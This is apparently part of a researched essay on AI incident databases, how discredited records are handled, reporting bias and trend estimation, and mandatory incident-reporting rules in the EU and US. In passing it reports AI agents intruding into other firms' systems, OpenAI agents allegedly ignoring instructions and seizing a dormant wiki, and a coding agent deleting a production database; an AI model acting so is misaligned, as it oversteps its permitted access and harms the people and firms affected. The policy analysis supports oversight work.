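This rule works best for cases like the Air Force story, where an editor can see from a dated retraction that the evidence has changed. It is less useful for Libya, because no later report overturned the panel's findings. The gap was in the original passage, so an editor would have to reread an old source to find it. The guide doesn't set a schedule for such checks, and its advice on audits focuses on problems such as inconsistent names, weak dates and overconfident titles.

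The guide also handles duplicates better than discredited reports. When editors merge two records, the retired record's number redirects readers to the surviving one. The guide does not describe a redirect or a label for a record removed because its report was discredited, so someone who follows an old citation might not be able to tell whether the number was wrong or the incident had been discredited. Anyone who downloaded the database before the removal would still have the old record.

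AIM's four-day limit on collecting articles makes later corrections difficult. A retraction published a month later could become a new entry beside the old one, or get no entry if the software didn't classify it as an incident.

### Do people forget the first version?

Psychologists have found that people often keep using information after learning it was wrong. In *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (1994), Johnson and Seifert gave people a series of messages about a warehouse fire. An early message said that a closet had contained paint and gas cylinders, and a later one said that the closet had been empty. Many readers who could recall the correction still blamed the paint and gas when they answered questions about the fire. They did this less often when the correction came with another explanation, such as arson.

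Misinformation has a small remaining influence, on average, after it is corrected. *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation in the Face of Correction* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found a correlation with a magnitude of 0.05, where zero would mean that corrections had removed the effect. The result barely met the usual threshold for statistical significance. An average can also hide large differences between cases. The studies tested people who had seen the correction, whereas many people who read about the drone attack probably never saw the correction to that story.

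Corrections worked better when they were coherent, fitted the audience's existing views and came from the source of the original error. They worked less well when the false claim had come from a credible source, when people had heard it several times, or when the correction was delayed.

Hamilton's correction had some of these advantages. He made it himself, and he explained where the story had come from. But he was a senior officer speaking about his own field, and news sites had already repeated his original account. Amazon was in a weaker position because it was responding to an accusation against itself. Even so, its explanation that an engineer had followed outdated advice is more useful to readers than a bare denial, because it gives them another account of what went wrong. Nobody can offer a replacement account for Libya because nobody has shown who or what chose the targets.

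### Should editors delete a collapsed record?

Deleting a false case removes it from future counts and stops the database from linking a company to harm that never occurred. It also avoids a problem with corrected pages, which is that readers may remember the original claim and forget the correction.

But news articles remain after a database deletes its record. Someone who reads an old article about the drone and searches a database for it would learn more from an entry explaining the retraction than from an empty results page. Without that entry, an editor might also add the story again, not knowing that a colleague had rejected it. And if the database deletes its records of collapsed reports, outsiders cannot work out how often it has been wrong.

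Scientific journals generally leave a retracted paper online and mark it as retracted, and Airwars' "discounted" grade serves a similar purpose. AI databases could do the same, but the label would need to be a separate field that software can read, because a program that counts incidents would ignore a note in the description. Totals and downloads should leave out collapsed records unless a researcher asks for them.

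The title has to change as well, since many people will read nothing else. A useful label for the Air Force story would be:

> The source withdrew this report on 2 June 2023. The colonel had described a thought experiment, and the Air Force says it never ran the simulation.

This gives readers an explanation to replace the one they are losing, and Johnson and Seifert's results suggest that will help. The Libyan record needs a different label, because "withdrawn" would be false. "Drone use reported, autonomous attack not established" would match what the UN panel's passage supports. The record of the March outages needs only a revised summary and a "disputed" mark on the cause.

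There should be an exception for private individuals. If a database wrongly names a person as a scammer or a suspect, keeping the name beside a correction could harm them for years. An editor can remove the name and keep the rest of the record, so readers still learn that the accusation was false.

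## How can a distorted record mislead risk assessment and policy?

An AI incident database can mislead anyone who uses it to judge which risks are growing, because some entries are false, duplicated or exaggerated and many real harms have no entry. Even if editors corrected every doubtful entry, the unreported harms would still be missing.

An editor can find a false entry by rereading its sources, but this won't reveal harms missing from the database. Even if the two kinds of error cancel out in the total, they can still mislead policy. Suppose a database held ten false records of outages caused by AI and missed ten cases of unfair credit scoring. Its total would be right, but a regulator who used it to assign inspectors would send too many to cloud companies and too few to banks.

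### What has to happen before a harm becomes a record?

In *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, Isaak Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters between a harm and a database entry:

1. **Detection:** someone notices the harm.
2. **Attribution:** someone recognises that AI played a part.
3. **Recording:** someone writes it down, and the document survives.
4. **Disclosure:** the information reaches a person who reports it.
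5. **Capture:** the database picks up the report.
6. **Scope:** the event fits the database's definition.

The December outage at Amazon Web Services passed the fourth filter because four people talked to a newspaper. A similar outage at a company whose engineers kept quiet would not have become public. The first filter delayed the cases in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems, because Anthropic did not notice them for months. Any count made in June 2026 would have missed them.

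A harm has to pass all six filters to reach the database, so their effects multiply. If one type of harm has a 90 per cent chance of passing each filter once it has passed the earlier ones, about 53 per cent of cases are recorded. For a second type with a 60 per cent chance at each filter, fewer than 5 per cent are. If both types happened equally often, the first would look more than 11 times as common as the second in the database.

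Harms are most likely to enter the record when they are sudden, dramatic and obviously connected to AI, and when the victim speaks English and has the means to complain. A fatal robotaxi crash meets most of these conditions, and a regulator will probably investigate it. A case of algorithmic bias that someone takes to court has a moderate chance of being recorded. Mengesha and colleagues illustrate the least likely cases with a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people in certain postcodes. No borrower can afford to challenge it and no journalist writes about it. The lender eventually replaces the model, and nobody ever identifies the pattern.

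The fifth filter depends heavily on where a few editors look. The AI Incident Database (AIID) added 109 records between February and April 2026, when Atherton was searching news sites in south-eastern Europe for incidents that editors had missed. At least seven of the 109 concern scams in Croatia and Bulgaria from 2023 and 2024. A chart of incidents by year would therefore have shown more incidents for 2023 and 2024 if it was drawn in May 2026 than if it was drawn that January.

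A recorded harm can still be hard to find. Ledford (2025), in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, looked for AI's effects on workers in two databases. The AIID had no direct way to select such cases, so Ledford searched its 721 incidents for seven terms such as "hiring" and "workplace". The terms matched more than 120 incidents, of which Ledford judged 57 to be about labour. The OECD's monitor has a category for workers, but Ledford warns that its reliance on news may over-represent sectors such as entertainment, where the Hollywood strikes attracted heavy coverage. An official who used the monitor to set priorities could give more attention to actors than to warehouse staff.

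The OECD acknowledges on its *AI Incidents* page that incidents reported in the media are probably only a small subset of the total. For most AI harms, nobody knows what share gets reported. As a rough comparison, research cited by Mengesha and colleagues, based on American surveys from 2005 to 2017, suggests that only about 4.8 per cent of victims of mass-market fraud complain to a government body or a Better Business Bureau. Most of those complaints presumably never become news stories.

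### Why can the count rise while a technology gets safer?

Four quantities determine how many records a database holds for a given type of harm:

recorded count = exposure × harm rate × reporting propensity + false entries

Exposure is the amount of use in which the harm could have occurred, and the harm rate is the number of harms per unit of use. Reporting propensity is the share of harms that pass all the filters. False entries include duplicates, events that never happened, and events unrelated to AI.

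Suppose people ask a chatbot about their medicines, and its advice sometimes harms them. From one year to the next, use doubles, the harm rate halves and reporting triples, perhaps because one case made the front pages and journalists began looking for others. The incident record contains no false entries.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 10 million | 20 million |
| Harms per million conversations | 100 | 50 |
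| Total harms | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share that reach the database | 2 per cent | 6 per cent |
| Records | 20 | 60 |

The count triples, although the chatbot causes the same number of harms as before and is half as likely to cause one in a given conversation. A regulator who saw only the last row might restrict a product that was becoming safer.

The count can also stay flat while a problem gets worse. If use and the harm rate both double while the share of harms that reach the database falls from 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent, the number of harms quadruples to 4,000 but the database still gains only 20 records. Rare harms may not appear at all. If each harm has a 2 per cent chance of being recorded, a type of harm that happened 50 times would have a 36 per cent chance of leaving no record. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers not to treat a lack of records as evidence that a country or sector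 has no incidents.

False records distort small categories the most. Three false records hardly change a total of 300, but they would double a category with three true ones. A researcher counting AI agents that disobeyed instructions could easily have numbers that small. Correcting for underreporting increases the error. An analyst who thinks 2 per cent of harms reach the database will multiply the count by 50, so each false record will add 50 harms that never happened to the estimate.

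Reported crashes involving self-driving cars have risen in the United States while the crash rate has fallen. Operators must report certain crashes to the federal road-safety agency, so these crashes are reported more consistently than incidents are in the news. Mengesha and colleagues found 537 relevant crash reports for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025, most of them about property damage. Over the same period, the distance driven rose from about 57 million miles to about 187 million, so crashes per million miles fell from about 9.4 to 5.4. The mileage is an estimate from industry figures, but only a large error would reverse the result.

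### Estimating harm and use separately

The rest of the method from Mengesha and colleagues extends this approach to harms with much poorer data. An analyst first writes a question in the SORT format (subject, opportunity, risk event, timeframe): "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?" This prevents the analyst from quietly changing what counts as harm from one year to the next.

The analyst then estimates harm and exposure for two periods, using the best available of four tiers of evidence:

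1. **Direct measurement** from an authoritative source, such as official crash reports.
2. **Proxies**, meaning several partial sources that together allow an estimate.
3. **Expert judgement**, in which specialists give a plausible range.
4. **Abstention**, when that range covers more than a factor of 100 or the experts cannot agree.

Abstention counts as a finding, because it tells policymakers that nobody can responsibly give them even a rough number. If the analyst can establish both trends, they lead to one of four categories, each with a suggested response:

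| | Harm rate falls | Harm rate rises |
|---|---|---|
| **Exposure rises** | Mitigating: keep monitoring closely | Escalating: act urgently |
| **Exposure falls** | Receding: continue the current strategy | Concentrating: protect the people still at risk |

Otherwise, the question is "unclassifiable".

The paper's main case concerns conversations in which American users seek support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The question is how many of these conversations each year involve the chatbot encouraging such thoughts or acts, or failing to discourage them.

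A language model searched the AIID and found two full matches for 2024, both individual suicides, for a harm count of two. For 2025 it found 12 full matches and a harm count of between 10,014 and 110,025. Six of the 12 concerned individual people, and three reported safety tests in which chatbots had responded badly. The other three were composite narratives, which describe a general pattern instead of one event. Nearly all of the increase in the harm count came from two of these, a statement by OpenAI about how many users show signs of suicidal thinking and an assessment of chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote harm.

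Someone who compared the two harm counts would conclude that the problem had grown at least 5,000-fold in a year, although the number of individual cases rose from two to six. The OECD's monitor had a similar problem, with eight full matches in 2024 and 77 in 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and composite narratives, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

The framework's own rule for database searches is to abstain if either period has fewer than three full matches, and 2024 had two in the AIID. The researchers therefore turned to proxies. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15 per cent of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It had also published how often different versions of its models responded badly to difficult conversations of this kind. The researchers applied these figures to an estimate of all American chatbot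 users:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | About 4 million | About 12 million |
| Conversations with a bad response | About 2.4 million | About 4 million |
| Share with a bad response | 60 per cent | 33 per cent |

Exposure tripled and the harm rate fell by almost half, so the paper classifies the trend as mitigating, with medium confidence. It repeats the calculation with randomly varied inputs to express the uncertainty, and assigns weights of 58.6 per cent to "mitigating", 31.6 per cent to "unclassifiable" and 9.8 per cent to "escalating".

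The method deliberately moves weight to "unclassifiable" when the random draws disagree about a trend's direction, so the 31.6 per cent is not the chance that nothing changed. Before this adjustment, about 82 per cent of the draws on the paper's inputs would be mitigating and about 14 per cent escalating. The weights also depend on a rough judgement that each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of two. With a factor of three, the same formula gives "mitigating" a weight of only about 39 per cent.

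The estimated harm rate fell only because OpenAI reported that its newer models respond better, and the researchers assumed that the same was true of other companies' chatbots. OpenAI has an interest in reporting improvement, and its share of users was shrinking. But even on the fairly pessimistic assumption that other chatbots handled a third of the conversations in 2025 and had not improved at all, the overall share of bad responses would still have fallen from 60 to about 42 per cent. It could have risen only if many people had moved to chatbots that responded much worse.

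"Mitigating" also doesn't mean fewer people came to harm. The estimated number of bad responses rose by about two-thirds, and the data don't show how many of them led to injury or death. A health official planning crisis services would care more about the number of bad responses than the rate, while an engineer assessing a safeguard would want the rate.

The method gave no answer to several other questions, including whether AI-enabled attacks on large financial firms were causing more data breaches. Verizon, a telecoms company that publishes an annual study of breaches, recorded a fall from 117 to 50 at large financial firms from one year to the next, but a rise from 927 to 1,300 across firms of all sizes. Neither pair of figures separates attacks that used AI from those that did not, and nobody knows how many attacks failed. An advocate could still use either pair to make a confident case.

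### Who uses the counts, and do they state the limits?

*Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of the annual AI Index from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), reports that the number of incidents in the AIID rose by 55 per cent, from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025. Other organisations reuse the index's figures. For example, Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) republished the counts up to 2024.

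The Stanford chapter warns that the AIID's coverage is skewed towards English-language media and prominent incidents, that it may under-represent less accessible regions, and that the totals for past years change. Our World in Data repeats the warning about past years. But the chapter does not adjust the incident counts for growth in the use of AI. ChatGPT's weekly users rose from about 300 million in January 2025 to about 850 million that December, according to the sources that Mengesha and colleagues used.

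The chapter points out that the AIID and the OECD's monitor both show a sharp increase. This is weak confirmation because both rely mainly on news and probably share many sources, so greater press interest in AI would raise both counts. A business survey in the same chapter is a more independent check because it doesn't depend on press coverage, though companies may miss or conceal incidents. The share of organisations that reported an AI incident was 8 per cent in both 2024 and 2025, but among those that had incidents, the share with three to five rose from 30 to 50 per cent.

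Warnings can also disappear when someone shortens a report. The first takeaway in the web summary of Stanford HAI's chapter gives the rise from 233 to 362 incidents but leaves out the chapter's warnings about the limits of those figures.

The OECD tries to allow for growing press interest by measuring incidents as a proportion of all AI news. Its monitor's front page describes this proportion as falling, but an OECD conference presentation from 2026 describes it as stable. The proportion is more informative than the raw count, but the amount of AI news is a poor measure of exposure. If newspapers ran twice as many stories about AI companies' share prices, the proportion about incidents would fall even if people were no safer.

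The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts media reports into 14 themes and tracks changes in each theme's share of coverage. Because the shares must add up to 100 per cent, a surge of stories about deepfakes will lower the share for health even if harm to patients is increasing. The paper's title and summary make clear that it measures media coverage, so a reader who takes "declining" to mean declining risk is adding an assumption.

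### Have the counts changed any decisions?

The organisations that keep these records want policymakers to use them. The OECD wrote that its monitor would "provide real-time evidence to support policy and regulatory decisions about AI". McGregor calls the AIID "the world's standard measure of AI harms in the real world", although McGregor and Atherton warn in their guide against treating the database as a complete statistical census.

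Such statements show what the databases are for, but not what effect they have had. McGregor gives two documented examples of their influence. *The Guardian* relied on the AIID's analysis when it reported that deepfake fraud had reached an "industrial scale", and the OECD used the database's earlier work in building its common reporting framework, which influenced how people define and report incidents. Neither example involved a government choosing a rule because a count had risen.

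Recent American proposals rely on a different argument. In 2026, Congressman Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill that would require AI developers to report critical incidents. The reason given in his office's announcement, *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, was that the country had no clear, formal way to learn when something goes wrong. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) reports a similar call from the Future Society, a non-profit, for a national incident database. A case for collecting better data doesn't depend on whether incidents are rising, so errors in the existing counts do little to weaken it.

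Incident counts could easily become more influential. Of 44 AI risk and safety professionals whom Mengesha and colleagues surveyed, 42 said they would use trend estimates from a dashboard if they could trust them. Staff at financial firms suggested the estimates could help set insurance prices, and campaigners said proof of increasing harm would make their case more persuasive. These people may be more interested in incident data than most of their colleagues. But if they relied on a misleading trend, an insurer could overcharge for a product that was getting safer, or a regulator could neglect a harm that seldom makes the news.

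Press coverage and incident counts might also reinforce each other. Scams using synthetic media were the largest category among the AIID's additions from February to April 2026, with 22 of the 109 records, and Atherton explains that their prominence in the press affects what the database collects. If a newspaper then cites the database as evidence that such scams are widespread, other journalists may look for more of them, and their articles will become new records. Deepfake fraud may well be growing quickly, but this loop would make the count grow faster than the fraud. Nobody has measured how strong the effect is.

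### When do biased records still help?

People who use incident data often argue that a consistent bias does not distort a trend. If a database captures 2 per cent of harms every year and has no false entries, then when the count doubles, harm has doubled too, because the 2 per cent cancels out. Mengesha and colleagues make a similar argument for comparing two periods, as long as the method of measurement stays the same.

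A rise in recorded incidents can be read as a rise in harm only if the share of incidents that gets recorded stays stable. In news-based records it usually doesn't, because an editor searches a new region, a company's scandal draws reporters to a subject, or a database changes its rules on outages. Official statistics can have the same problem. The FBI's internet crime report for 2025 was the first with a section on AI, and it counted about 4,400 investment-fraud complaints that mentioned AI. Analysts can't work out the growth since 2024 without a comparable figure for that year. Even when the share recorded is stable, the trend shows only the change in total harm. To judge whether a technology has become more dangerous, an analyst also needs to know how much people are exposed to it.

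Researchers could make the bias more consistent over time by running the same searches on the same news outlets every year. They could also count only the incidents that editors added within, say, 12 months of the event, so that every year has had equal time to accumulate records. Neither step would correct for changes in what journalists choose to cover.

Another defence, from Mengesha and colleagues, is that even a database with some overcounting probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most harms, because so many cases go unreported. This is plausible for large categories, but in small ones a few false entries or composite narratives could push the count above the true number. The "harm count" of at least 10,014 for chatbots and self-harm is a minimum only if readers accept a language model's estimates of how many people two general articles describe.

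Comparing individual cases avoids some of these problems. *From Incidents to Insights* acknowledges that sampling bias heavily affects the AIID's statistics, but uses the records to study why companies responded publicly to some incidents and not others. It found that companies were no more likely to be held accountable when it was publicly known who had built and run the system. Such comparisons fail if a company's response made the incident more likely to be recorded. A public apology creates another news story, so the database may miss many incidents where the company stayed silent.

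A single case can show that a failure is possible, but only if it is well supported. If a coding agent did delete PocketOS's production database and its backups, then an agent with that level of access can do so, and an engineer has good reason to restrict its permissions without waiting for a second example, a count or an exposure figure. The Air Force's drone story cannot show that a failure is possible, because the events never took place, and the Kiro outage can do so only to the extent that readers believe the newspaper's four sources.

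A failure that has occurred may still be very rare, and the product may have changed since. Atherton and McGregor warn that a system from 2022 may have little in common with the version on sale in 2026 except its name. Engineers can use an old incident to decide what to test for, but only a new test will show whether the current version still fails in the same way.

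## Would mandatory reporting settle the disputes?

Public records of AI incidents depend on what companies disclose, what employees leak and what journalists pursue. A legal duty to report reduces that dependence by requiring the company that has the logs to notify a regulator. The European Union and several American states have created such duties for AI. The rules differ in how sure a company must be that its AI was involved before it has to report, and this difference matters most when the cause is in dispute.

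### What do the rules require?

The EU's AI Act contains two reporting duties. Article 73 covers "high-risk" AI systems, a category that includes software for screening job applicants. Article 55 covers the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act describes as having "systemic risk". A voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed in 2025, sets deadlines for reports on these models.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers of the largest models. The oldest rule in the table is a 2021 crash-reporting order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator.

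| | EU Article 73 | EU Article 55 and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | NHTSA crash order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of high-risk systems | Providers of models with systemic risk | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Large developers of frontier models | Named vehicle makers and operators |
| What counts | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law | The same, and the Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | Catastrophic harm; death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control; some deception of the developer by a model | Catastrophic-scale harm, security breaches and loss of control | Certain crashes with automation in use in the previous 30 seconds |
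| Belief that triggers the duty | A causal link, or its reasonable likelihood | Under the Code, a link that is established or reasonably suspected | Discovery of the incident | Knowledge of the incident; the 2025 bill added "reasonable belief" | Notice of a crash, even an unverified allegation |
| Deadline | 15 days; 10 after a death; two for critical infrastructure or widespread infringements | "Without undue delay"; two to 15 days under the Code | 15 days; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours | Five days for serious crashes, monthly for minor ones |
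| Who sees the report | National authorities, which inform the Commission | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A state office | NHTSA |
| What is published | No duty to publish | No duty to publish | An anonymised annual summary, from 2027 | No duty to publish individual reports | Most fields, with some redactions |
| Status in December 2026 | In force on paper | In force, and enforceable since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Starts in January 2027 | In force, as amended in June 2025 |

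*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* objects that the European definition of a serious incident, which DLA Piper (2025) quotes, excludes many harms that are serious by common-sense standards. The paper describes the Californian and New York laws as "narrower still".

Illinois's SB 315, a similar law signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. An auditor might find an incident that the developer had missed or decided not to report.

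### Have the European dates moved?

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main requirements for high-risk AI systems. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, the deadline for stand-alone uses such as hiring moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and the deadline for AI built into regulated products moved from August 2027 to August 2028.

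The amendment kept Article 73's original start date of 2 August 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* therefore lists the reporting duty as applying since then to AI in certain regulated products. However, the EU postponed the rules that define a high-risk system. The amended Act also exempts most systems on the market before the new dates, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Article 73 is probably in force but binds few companies so far, if any.

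The duty for general-purpose models has applied since August 2025. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, gained the power to enforce it a year later. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

### How sure must a company be?

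*Article 73* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires the provider of a high-risk system to report any serious incident to the authorities. The provider must report immediately after establishing a causal link between the system and the incident, or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link", and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. After a death, the provider must report as soon as it suspects a link, and no later than ten days after learning of the incident. It may send an incomplete report and finish it later.

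Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to decide which emergency patients a doctor sees first, and a patient it ranked as low priority dies. The manufacturer may believe that a nurse who typed in the wrong age was mostly to blame, but still suspect that the ranking contributed to the death. It would have to report the death and could explain its view of the cause in the same document.

That report would not settle the dispute, but it would help preserve the evidence. Article 73 requires the provider to investigate, and to tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect a later study of the causes. Without such a rule, a company could replace a faulty model before investigators had a chance to test it.

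A user's mistake doesn't remove the duty to report, because the European definition covers harm that an AI system "directly or indirectly" leads to. Amazon said the cause of one of its March incidents was "unrelated to AI" because an engineer had followed an AI tool's bad advice. Under the European definition, that would be an indirect link, but the incident would have to be reported only if it had caused one of the listed harms.

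This trigger's weakness is that the company decides how likely the link is. The Act gives no percentage, and a company that blames its user can conclude that there is no link. The Commission's September 2025 draft guidance clarifies other terms. For example, it lists downtime and unexpected behaviour as possible malfunctions, according to Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance*. Web searches turn up no final version of the guidance.

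California's trigger is easier to avoid because the 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident. A company that doesn't examine its logs may never have to report. Anthropic took more than three months to discover that its models had broken into real companies' systems.

NHTSA's order applies regardless of what caused a crash, so an operator can't avoid reporting by disputing the cause. It also concedes nothing by reporting. A robotaxi operator must report a qualifying crash if the automated system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, even if a human driver ran into the back of a stationary robotaxi. The duty applies even if the operator learns of the crash from a news article or a lawsuit and hasn't verified the allegation.

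### Would Amazon have had to report the December outage?

Amazon would not have owed a report under any of these rules:

- Article 73 did not yet apply, and the outage hit a Chinese region of AWS, whereas providers report to the EU country where an incident occurs. A general coding agent such as Kiro is also not on the Act's high-risk list. Nor is the loss of a spending dashboard for 13 hours a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure.
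- Article 55 requires serious harm too, and it puts the duty on the developer of the underlying model. Kiro launched with Anthropic's Claude models, so Anthropic might have been responsible for reporting an incident whose logs Amazon held.
- SB 53 took effect about two weeks after the outage, which in any case injured nobody and came nowhere near a catastrophe.
- The New York and Illinois laws were more than a year away, and New York's covers only much graver events.
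- NHTSA's order applies only to vehicles.

The outage fails the earlier tests of scope and harm, so nobody would have reached the dispute over whether Kiro or the engineer's permissions caused it.

If the outage had happened in Europe, the EU's NIS2 directive, which isn't about AI, might have been more useful. It requires cloud providers to report significant incidents whatever the cause, and to give the likely root cause in a final report. Jones Walker (2025) explains that where NIS2 or similar laws already require reports, companies generally report only fundamental-rights violations under the AI Act. Regulators could therefore learn of an AI-related outage that never enters any AI record.

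A rule modelled on the crash order might require a cloud provider to report any failure of a customer service that lasted over an hour if an AI agent had changed the system in the hour before. If the newspaper's sources are right, Amazon would have had to report the December outage under such a rule, though it could still have blamed the engineer. The rule would also bring in reports of many outages that agents had nothing to do with. To learn whether agents make outages more common, a regulator would also need reports of outages that didn't follow a change by an agent, and figures on how many changes agents and people each make.

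### What happened when OpenAI had to decide?

OpenAI has several times faced the question of whether EU rules require it to report an incident. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that its models' intrusion at Hugging Face was reportable, but warn that future incidents may not be. OpenAI did disclose the intrusion to the AI Office. The Code gives a company five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, counted from when it learns that its model was involved.

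California's law probably did not require a report on the same intrusion, since nobody was hurt. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) use the case to argue for better information-sharing requirements.

OpenAI also reported a May episode in which thousands of its agents allegedly ignored instructions and took control of a German website, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). The site was a dormant wiki. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, notes that nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running and no published account describes serious damage. The company may have reported the episode out of caution, since under the Code, reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing.

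But a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI filed no formal report on a security incident known as "RubyGems", according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026). The article notes that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report. OpenAI may have applied a consistent test to all three events, but outsiders can't check this because the reports are confidential.

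*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI Office is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' attacks on other firms, and that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. One possible reason for doubt is that the Act exempts the testing of models before they go on the market, and one of the models that entered Hugging Face's systems was unreleased.

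*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission was still asking both companies how many incidents had happened and where they had affected the EU. More than a year after the reporting duty began, the Commission did not have a reliable count.

### What did compulsory crash reports achieve?

NHTSA's first release of data under its reporting order, in June 2022, listed 392 crashes over about ten months involving driver-assistance systems, which need an attentive human driver, and 130 involving automated driving systems. No comparable national count had existed before.

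Tesla accounted for 273 of the 392 reported crashes and Honda for 90, but these counts did not show that Teslas were more dangerous. NHTSA warned that it had not adjusted them for the number of vehicles or the distance they travelled. Tesla's cars also send crash data to the company automatically, while some other manufacturers may learn of a crash only when a customer complains. Manufacturers with the same legal duty to report can therefore have very different shares of the reported crashes.

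Redactions make comparison harder still. A company can ask NHTSA to withhold the description of a crash, the software version and whether the vehicle was operating in conditions it was designed for. In 2025 Waymo's descriptions were public, while Tesla withheld those for its robotaxis in Austin. Readers could often tell whether a Waymo had been struck from behind, but they had much less information about who caused a Tesla crash.

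The order has also exposed a company's incomplete reporting. In October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. The company later agreed to pay a $1.5 million civil penalty and, in a separate criminal case, a $500,000 fine for filing a false report.

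Compulsory reporting did not get an honest account from Cruise at first, but the company was penalized for the omission. Amazon took no comparable legal risk when it called the December outage "brief" in a blog post. Investigators in the Cruise case also had video, so they could compare Cruise's statements with what the car had done.

NHTSA loosened the order in June 2025. Companies now have five days instead of one to report a serious crash. They must report a minor crash of an automated vehicle only if the property damage is likely to exceed $1,000, and they no longer have to report a driver-assistance crash merely because a vehicle needed towing. The change reduces paperwork, but a fall in driver-assistance reports since then might reflect only the new rule.

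The new reporting threshold also complicates the finding that self-driving cars crashed less often per mile in 2025 than in 2024. At the 2024 rate, the miles driven in 2025 would have produced about 1,760 reports, but Mengesha and colleagues found 1,021. The threshold could explain the whole gap only if it had removed about 740 minor crashes from the count in little more than six months, which is more than all the crashes they counted for 2024. The improvement is therefore probably real, though perhaps smaller than it looks.

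### How could lawmakers design a better system?

Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim studied nine American industries, including nuclear power, rail and medicine, for *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. They identify seven choices that a designer has to make:

- whether the aim is to learn from incidents or to hold companies accountable
- who reports, and to whom
- whether to cover safety, security or rights
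- whether to include hazards and near misses as well as harm
- whether reporting is compulsory
- who knows the reporter's identity
- what the recipient does with the report

Wei and Heim argue that one system rarely serves both learning and accountability, because people who fear a fine will hold back information. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives the reporting duty both aims, early warning of dangerous patterns and clear accountability for providers. If Wei and Heim are right, the EU will get less candid reports than it would from a system built only for learning, but it will have stronger means of punishing companies that hide information.

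For severe incidents, they suggest a compulsory first report soon after discovery, with details to follow, as Article 73 already allows. They also want precise thresholds, citing American state laws on reporting data breaches. Some states exempted encrypted data, and companies then failed to report thefts in which the criminals had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 per cent. A company could similarly avoid reporting an AI failure by calling it "user error" if the law covers only failures "caused by AI".

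Voluntary reports could cover the near misses that a high threshold leaves out. But Wei and Heim doubt that AI companies would copy aviation's confidential scheme successfully. A version for American railways attracted only 23 of about 800 companies. AI developers compete fiercely and guard technical details, and their staff have almost no unions to help run such a programme.

CSET proposes combining three reporting channels. Companies would have to report certain incidents, individuals and groups could report others voluntarily, and the public, journalists and watchdogs would have their own channel. CSET's review of healthcare found that voluntary reporting alone missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare. CSET also recommends exploring automatic data collection, which would reduce reliance on a company's later account.

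The hybrid model suits contested incidents better than any single rule in the table. Under it, the four people who described the Kiro outage to a newspaper could have gone to an official body instead, with legal protection. That body would still need access to Amazon's logs. Neither proposal has been tried in AI, and Wei and Heim did not weigh the costs of reporting against its benefits.

### Should the reports be public?

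Companies and their staff write more frankly when they don't expect their words to be used in a lawsuit. Wei and Heim cite a survey in which 72 per cent of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law protected the reports from use in court. Firms that fear litigation may also keep fewer records, which would hurt investigators more than secrecy would. Publishing technical details can also help attackers.

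But a confidential report can settle a dispute only for the people allowed to read it. Hennis notes that the Commission would not say when OpenAI's report on the German wiki arrived or which provision it came under, so outsiders cannot judge whether it was on time. Secrecy also hides weak supervision. Uuk summarises an open letter to EU leaders that complains that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations and asks the EU to build the capacity to verify them.

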